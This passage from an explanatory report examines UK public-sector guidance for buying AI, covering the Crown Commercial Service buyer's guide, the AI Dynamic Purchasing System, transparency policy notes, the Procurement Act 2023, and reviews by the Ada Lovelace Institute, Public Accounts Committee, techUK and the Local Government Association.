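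Items 11 and 12 depend on the terms of the CCS agreement the council uses. Most CCS agreements use a standard public sector contract with its own provisions on intellectual property and data protection, and buyers can change these only as far as the agreement and procurement law allow. The Crown Commercial Service explains this after the twelve points, but the council should read the terms before it drafts those two items. The AI DPS has intellectual property terms made for AI, so an item that fits there may not fit on a framework for office software. Tse had promised that CCS would review its terms for this purpose, but the guide leaves buyers to check them.

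### The documents behind the guide

Much of the guide consists of links to other documents, some of which bind buyers more than others. The strictest is *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* (2023), the government's general guidance on digital projects, whose second edition added material on AI and intellectual property. Central government departments and their arm's-length bodies must follow the playbook or explain why they haven't. The Cabinet Office can enforce this through its spending controls, which apply to projects above £20 million, and the Treasury can do so through its approvals. Councils only have to take the playbook into account.

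Public bodies can also buy AI without realising it. The council might buy ordinary repairs software and find out a year later that a model ranks the requests. The government addressed this in *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024), which gives the example of a video conferencing system. The system may include AI that transcribes meetings, so the buyer should make sure the contract prevents the supplier from training models on the recordings without written approval.

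The PPN offers three sample questions. Two are alternative ways to ask whether a bidder used AI to write its tender, and the third is whether the product or service uses AI. Buyers should not score the answers, although they can score other questions about AI that are specific to the contract. Leaving the answers unscored probably makes suppliers more candid, because they lose no marks for an honest "yes". But if the answer matters, the buyer needs a scored question as well, and the data ethics questions are an obvious place to look for one. The PPN also partly fulfils Tse's third and fourth promises by allowing suppliers to use AI in their bids and warning buyers to expect more bids and leave time to check them.

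CDDO's Generative AI Framework sets out ten principles for using generative AI in government. Tse had written that it would include sections on ethics and on buying generative AI. CCS's guide describes the framework only as guidance on safe and secure use, although the section on buying would have been the obvious one to recommend.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a consistent way to publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, it covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them, so the repairs ranking would qualify. The council would need details from its supplier to complete a record, so it should ask for them in the specification. CCS recommends the standard under ethics but does not connect it to the specification.

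The position in 2024 was as follows:

| Document | What a buyer gets from it | Central government | Councils and other public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guidelines for AI procurement* | Advice on each stage of a purchase | Recommended | May follow it |
| *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* | Advice on digital contracts, including AI | Comply or explain | Expected to take it into account |
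| *PPN 02/24 Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* | Sample questions about suppliers' use of AI | Should note it; the questions are optional | May apply it |
| Generative AI Framework | Principles for using generative AI | Guidance | A useful reference, in CCS's view |
| Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | A standard format for publishing details of tools | To become a requirement for all departments | Voluntary, with plans to extend the requirement |

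Nothing in the last column is compulsory, although the council would still have to obey data protection and equality law.

### The risks in Taylor's slides

Taylor, CCS's head of strategy for software and hardware, was blunter than the guide about commercial risk. According to one of the slides, AI "is not cheap!" and getting it wrong could also cost a lot. On lock-in, Taylor told buyers to plan for a change of supplier, consider how explainable the algorithms are, and ask how they would get their data back. The answer to that last question is in the council's item 5.

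Taylor also raised indemnity, which the guide does not mention by name. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a chatbot reproduces a publisher's text and the publisher sues the council, an indemnity from the supplier would cover the council's costs. Without one, the council might have to pay first and then try to prove that the supplier had broken the contract. The council's item 12 covers losses from the supplier's errors, but it is not clear that this includes copyright claims, so the council should add a separate line for them.

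Human oversight is not among the twelve points either, and buyers encounter it only in the data ethics questions. Taylor wanted a human to stay "in the loop" wherever AI is involved in decisions. Another slide allows the level of human involvement to vary by type of use, and lists "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command" as alternatives. Usually, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person in command decides whether and how to use the system.

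The council receives 36,000 requests a year, so a single clerk in the loop would have to approve more than 140 rankings every working day and might soon start approving them without reading them.

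## 2025 and 2026: a new name, changed rules and evidence of use

In August 2026 the GCA was still offering version 1.0 of Crown Commercial Service's general buyer's guide, and it does not seem to have released a newer one by December. By then procurement law had changed, and so had several of the documents and organisations the guide mentions. Most of these changes only make a name or a link out of date, but the change in the law can make the guide wrong, depending on which agreement the buyer uses.

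### The Procurement Act

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025, four months later than planned, and replaced the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Crown Commercial Service tells buyers to follow the 2015 regulations when they amend the terms of a contract, but those regulations do not apply to purchases made under the new Act.

But the Act is not retroactive, and agreements already live continue under the 2015 regulations, according to the Government Commercial Agency. All eight of the guide's examples predate the Act. If the council with the housing repair requests ran a competition on the AI DPS today, the 2015 regulations would still apply and the guide would be right.

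Relying on the guide is riskier for newer agreements, so buyers need to check an agreement's age first. By March 2026, the Crown Commercial Service (CCS) was recommending Back Office Software 2, while the guide lists its predecessor. According to Procure Plus' *Transitional arrangements*, only the new Act applies to an agreement if CCS or the GCA began procuring it after 24 February 2025.

The same date determines which policy note on AI transparency applies. *PPN 017* (2025) is for purchases under the new Act, and PPN 02/24, the one in the guide, is for older agreements. The civil service website still has a page for the earlier note, Procurement Pathway's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*. The Cabinet Office updated the legal terms in the new version but kept the policy and the sample questions, so a buyer who opened the wrong note would do little harm.

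### Other names and links

On 10 February 2025, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared digital services for government, announced a new general guide to AI in *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government*. The AI Playbook in effect succeeded the Generative AI Framework. It also covers machine learning, speech recognition and computer vision, according to Government Transformation's *Government launches AI playbook to drive digital transformation*, and it has a section on buying AI. The link to the older framework is probably the worst of the old links in the Crown Commercial Service's guide, because it sends a council buying an ordinary prediction model to a document about generative AI. The Cabinet Office also still recommended the older framework in PPN 017, which it published a week after the AI Playbook's launch.

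The Government Digital Service (GDS) planned to update the playbook's section on buying AI with the Government Commercial Function in April 2026, according to the GDS *Guidance for AI adoption*. Buyers should check that section for current advice before turning to the CCS guide.

The Government Digital Service has also replaced the Data Ethics Framework. Its *Building trust in data and AI* (2025) introduced the new version with a self-assessment tool. The new *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025) explicitly covers buying AI as well as developing and using it. CCS's sixth point for drafting requirements, to apply the framework, is still good advice, but a buyer should apply the new version. Suppliers on the AI DPS may have to apply it too, since the letter of understanding commits them to keep up with changing government standards.

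Two of the organisations behind the older guidance no longer exist separately. CDDO became part of a new, larger GDS in January 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). CCS correctly credits CDDO with the Generative AI Framework, but a buyer with a question would now have to ask GDS. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) absorbed the Office for AI, which had led the work on the *Guidelines for AI procurement*. The CCS guide links to the guidelines without naming the Office for AI, so it needed no correction.

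The change from CCS to the GCA in April 2026 made little difference to buyers. Existing contracts remain valid and buyers use the AI DPS as before. In the guide, the change affects the name on the cover, the web links and an email address for people who want to influence future agreements. The GCA is an arm's-length body of the Cabinet Office, and the two published an agreement on their working relationship in November 2026, which is listed among the GCA's corporate reports (Government Commercial Agency, 2026).

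### The AI DPS in 2026

CCS extended the AI DPS twice. In September 2024 it moved the end date to November 2026, according to the Government Commercial Agency. In November 2025 it moved the end date to 23 February 2029 and raised the estimated value to £400 million. The estimate had been £200 million in a 2024 notice on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts.

The second extension was meant to allow enough time to design a replacement, according to Crown Commercial Service's *Extension of existing Dynamic Purchasing System for Artificial Intelligence DPS* (2025). CCS had already designed one replacement, RM6201, and put it on hold in 2023.

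CCS chose the latest date allowed. According to Procure Plus, any DPS that began under the old law must end by 23 February 2029. Contracts under the AI DPS can last four years, so a council that signs one in the final week could still be using it in 2033. That contract would fall under regulations from 2015, and its supplier would have accepted entry conditions from 2020.

The £400 million is an estimate of possible spending over the life of the system, and CCS guarantees suppliers no business. The estimate had doubled, so CCS probably expected demand to grow, but the figure does not show how much buyers have spent.

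By May 2026 the AI DPS had 598 suppliers, and about 85% of them, or roughly 500, were small or medium-sized. Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, gave these figures in a letter to the Public Accounts Committee. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises and quotes the letter. The figures show that small companies can get onto the list, but not how many have won a contract.

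A long list also makes more work for the buyer. If forty companies match the council's search and ten of them bid, the council has to mark more than 300 answers to the data ethics questions.

Ministers treat the AI DPS as the main way to buy AI expertise. In the Cabinet Office's *Public Sector* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Chris Ward said all suppliers had to meet "the required standards and assessment criteria" to join, and that this ensured high-quality expertise. The entry tests hardly support that claim, since a company could pass them all and still build poor models.

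### Webinars for buyers and suppliers

CCS aimed its AI events at suppliers at least as much as at buyers. In March 2026, it was advertising two series of webinars, both with dates to be confirmed. One, on AI in the legal sector, had separate sessions for buyers and suppliers. Law firms and other experts would demonstrate how AI was changing legal services and answer questions.

The other series was for suppliers, especially small companies and charities. It covered how to register for CCS's AI agreements, common problems in procurement, and case studies from small companies that already sold AI to the public sector. CCS also planned a free, in-person Technology Forum for buyers on good practice in buying AI and other technology.

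The AI page listed no session on the ethics questions. The forum might have covered them, but it had no date. By July the page, now called the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial intelligence solutions*, no longer listed the events. Buyers could still email the agency for its analysis of the AI market and follow links to other organisations' advice, including the Local Government Association's AI hub.

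### Evidence of use

Large buyers use the AI DPS. In a notice to possible suppliers, *Artificial Intelligence as a Service Delivery Partner*, the Home Office announced that it would run a competition through the system. It told companies to register as soon as possible because registration could take up to 15 days. This early notice does not mention the ethics documents, but the Home Office could have added them to the tender later.

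There is much less evidence that buyers use the data ethics questions. The template and the letter of understanding are still among the AI DPS documents on the Government Commercial Agency website, and the letter is still version 1.0, but this shows only that buyers can find them. Neither CCS nor the GCA seems to have published a count of tenders that included the questions, or an example of a supplier's answers. The GCA could find out fairly easily whether buyers use the questions by asking them for a sample of their tender documents.

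Many public bodies also buy AI with no competition. Under the Labour government elected in July 2024, they signed more than 280 such deals, worth over £500 million, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026). They agreed another 42 with limited competition. The campaign group used data from Sell to State, a company that tracks public contracts.

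The total is a rough guide at best. Sell to State searched contract descriptions for terms such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", so it missed some large deals, including a £240 million contract between the data company Palantir and the Ministry of Defence. The biggest contract it found was only partly about AI, since it was for training civil servants in leadership and management as well. The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts because their value was below the threshold, which is £207,720 for councils.

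Good Law Project left out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers, so its figures don't show how buyers behave on the AI DPS. They do show that the public sector gets a lot of AI without running a tender in which it could ask CCS's questions. If the council bought its repairs tool for £150,000 from the only company it spoke to, it could still send that company the template. But it would have no other bids to compare the answers with, and less power to insist on good answers.

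### The Ada Lovelace Institute's review

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, reviewed 16 pieces of guidance, legislation and policy in *Buying AI* (2024). It concluded that English councils had no clear or comprehensive account of how to buy AI in the public interest. The documents contained 14 terms related to fairness and eight related to transparency, often without clear definitions. Councils also had several kinds of impact assessment to choose from but little help in deciding which to do first.

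None of CCS's AI guidance was among the 16 documents. The only one credited to CCS was a policy note on social value, credited jointly to other parts of the Cabinet Office. The institute finished its project before the July 2024 general election, so it probably could not have included the general buyer's guide, but the data ethics questions had existed for several years.

The institute chose the documents with help from people involved in public procurement. Perhaps those people did not know about the questions, or thought of them as paperwork for one agreement rather than guidance. The questions' absence is only weak evidence that few councils used them, but it is consistent with how little CCS had done to promote them outside the AI DPS.

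The omission also weakens the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that there was little practical guidance on how to talk to suppliers about the social effects of their products, for example by asking for data to test. CCS's template has questions about bias, training data and independent audits. These address part of the criticism, but not the complaint that councils have no clear way to hold a supplier to its answers.

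The institute suggested that CCS could design and pilot an algorithmic impact assessment standard for councils. A council would use it to identify possible harms early in the process and raise them with the supplier. CCS does not appear to have taken up the idea. A standard assessment would give the council's staff a list of topics and the method they lack for checking their repair records for bias. But it could also become another form to complete, and the institute warned that too many assessments could overload councils and make each one less effective.

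### The Public Accounts Committee and the missing AI procurement framework

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, was more concerned about value for money and competition. In March 2025 it reported complaints that a few large companies dominated the AI market and that government's buying methods were too slow for a fast-changing field. Slow methods increase the risk of lock-in, because a buyer can end up tied to a product that is already out of date.

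In January 2025, the government had promised an "AI sourcing and procurement framework", with rapid procurement and national tenders where appropriate. "Framework" here seems to mean a general approach to buying AI, not a framework agreement. The Public Accounts Committee asked DSIT and the Cabinet Office to explain how the framework would give small suppliers a chance, use government's spending power, fit the wider strategy for buying technology, and ensure the people making purchasing decisions had the right digital skills.

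The last request is the most relevant to CCS's guidance. A longer list of questions won't help much if nobody at the buying organisation can assess the answers, and 70% of the government bodies that replied to a National Audit Office survey struggled to recruit and keep staff with AI skills. The Public Accounts Committee also found that public bodies had published only 33 records of their algorithmic tools by January 2025. CCS's guide recommends the standard for these records, but few organisations were following it.

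In the May 2026 letter, Mian moved the date for the government's answer to the procurement recommendation from January to September 2026. DSIT attributed its delays in general to limited resources, reorganisation (including the changes at the GCA) and the time needed to embed the work across government. Mian wrote that DSIT had meanwhile worked with the GCA to improve the existing ways to buy AI, "particularly the AI Dynamic Purchasing System", and that the departments were testing what the Procurement Act allowed.

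The government does not seem to have published the framework by December. Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) describes a separate £100 million scheme that the government opened on 1 September. The scheme pays British companies to test technology that is past the early research stage, and offers nothing to councils that want to buy finished products. Its four competitions cover NHS productivity, computing efficiency, defence and the security of AI agents.

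The 598 suppliers partly address the worry about large companies, and the improvements to the AI DPS may also help buyers. But the Committee had asked for a public explanation of the new approach, which a longer list of suppliers does not provide. MPs had a similar complaint about a separate report on digital suppliers. Several of its recommendations had been marked as closed without being fully implemented, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026).

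### techUK's workshop

In March 2026 techUK brought together AI companies, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers to discuss how to evaluate AI products. Phil Belzar, CCS's commercial lead for AI and automation, gave the keynote on the government's arrangements for buying AI. According to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), participants concluded that suppliers disclosed too little and that buyers lacked the knowledge or bargaining power to get more. They also said that buyers rarely asked for model cards (short documents about how a model was trained and tested and where it performs badly) because most could not interpret one.

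A single workshop that covered private companies as well as public bodies can't show how common these problems are among CCS's customers. Still, techUK had little reason to exaggerate its own industry's failure to disclose information.

Participants also described suppliers switching on AI features in products that customers had already bought, sometimes without telling them. The sample question in the policy notes would not reveal this, because a bidder can truthfully answer that its product contains no AI and then add some a year later. The council would need a contract term requiring the supplier to give notice and get approval before adding any AI.

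### The Local Government Association's guide

CCS contributed to *Responsibly buying AI*, a more detailed guide for English councils from the Local Government Association, which represents councils. The association developed it with the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the regulators for equality and data protection. The guide covers both AI that a council buys at the start and AI that a supplier adds later through an upgrade or a change to the contract.

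The guide has separate questions for each role in a purchase. Everyone considers the effects on equality and data protection. Project managers then have questions to answer before the tender, procurement officers have help with specifications and interviews, and other sections are for staff who review bids or manage the contract. CCS gave buyers almost no help with reviewing bids or managing contracts.

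The questions also have more legal force. Equality law requires councils to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability, and councils keep this duty when a company does the work. They cannot use a lack of time or money as an excuse. Before deciding to buy the repairs tool, for example, the council would have to consider whether the ranking could disadvantage disabled tenants. Under CCS's template, it first had to decide whether its tender had an "ethical dimension".

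The Local Government Association advises councils to match their effort to the possible harm, so AI for managing traffic needs less attention than AI that identifies vulnerable people or possible criminal behaviour. Its guide does not treat ethics as a separate subject and barely covers price, intellectual property or lock-in, so a council would still need CCS's twelve points for the commercial side. But the association is clearer than CCS about when to stop, stating that a council can decide not to buy if it can't reduce or manage the risks it finds.
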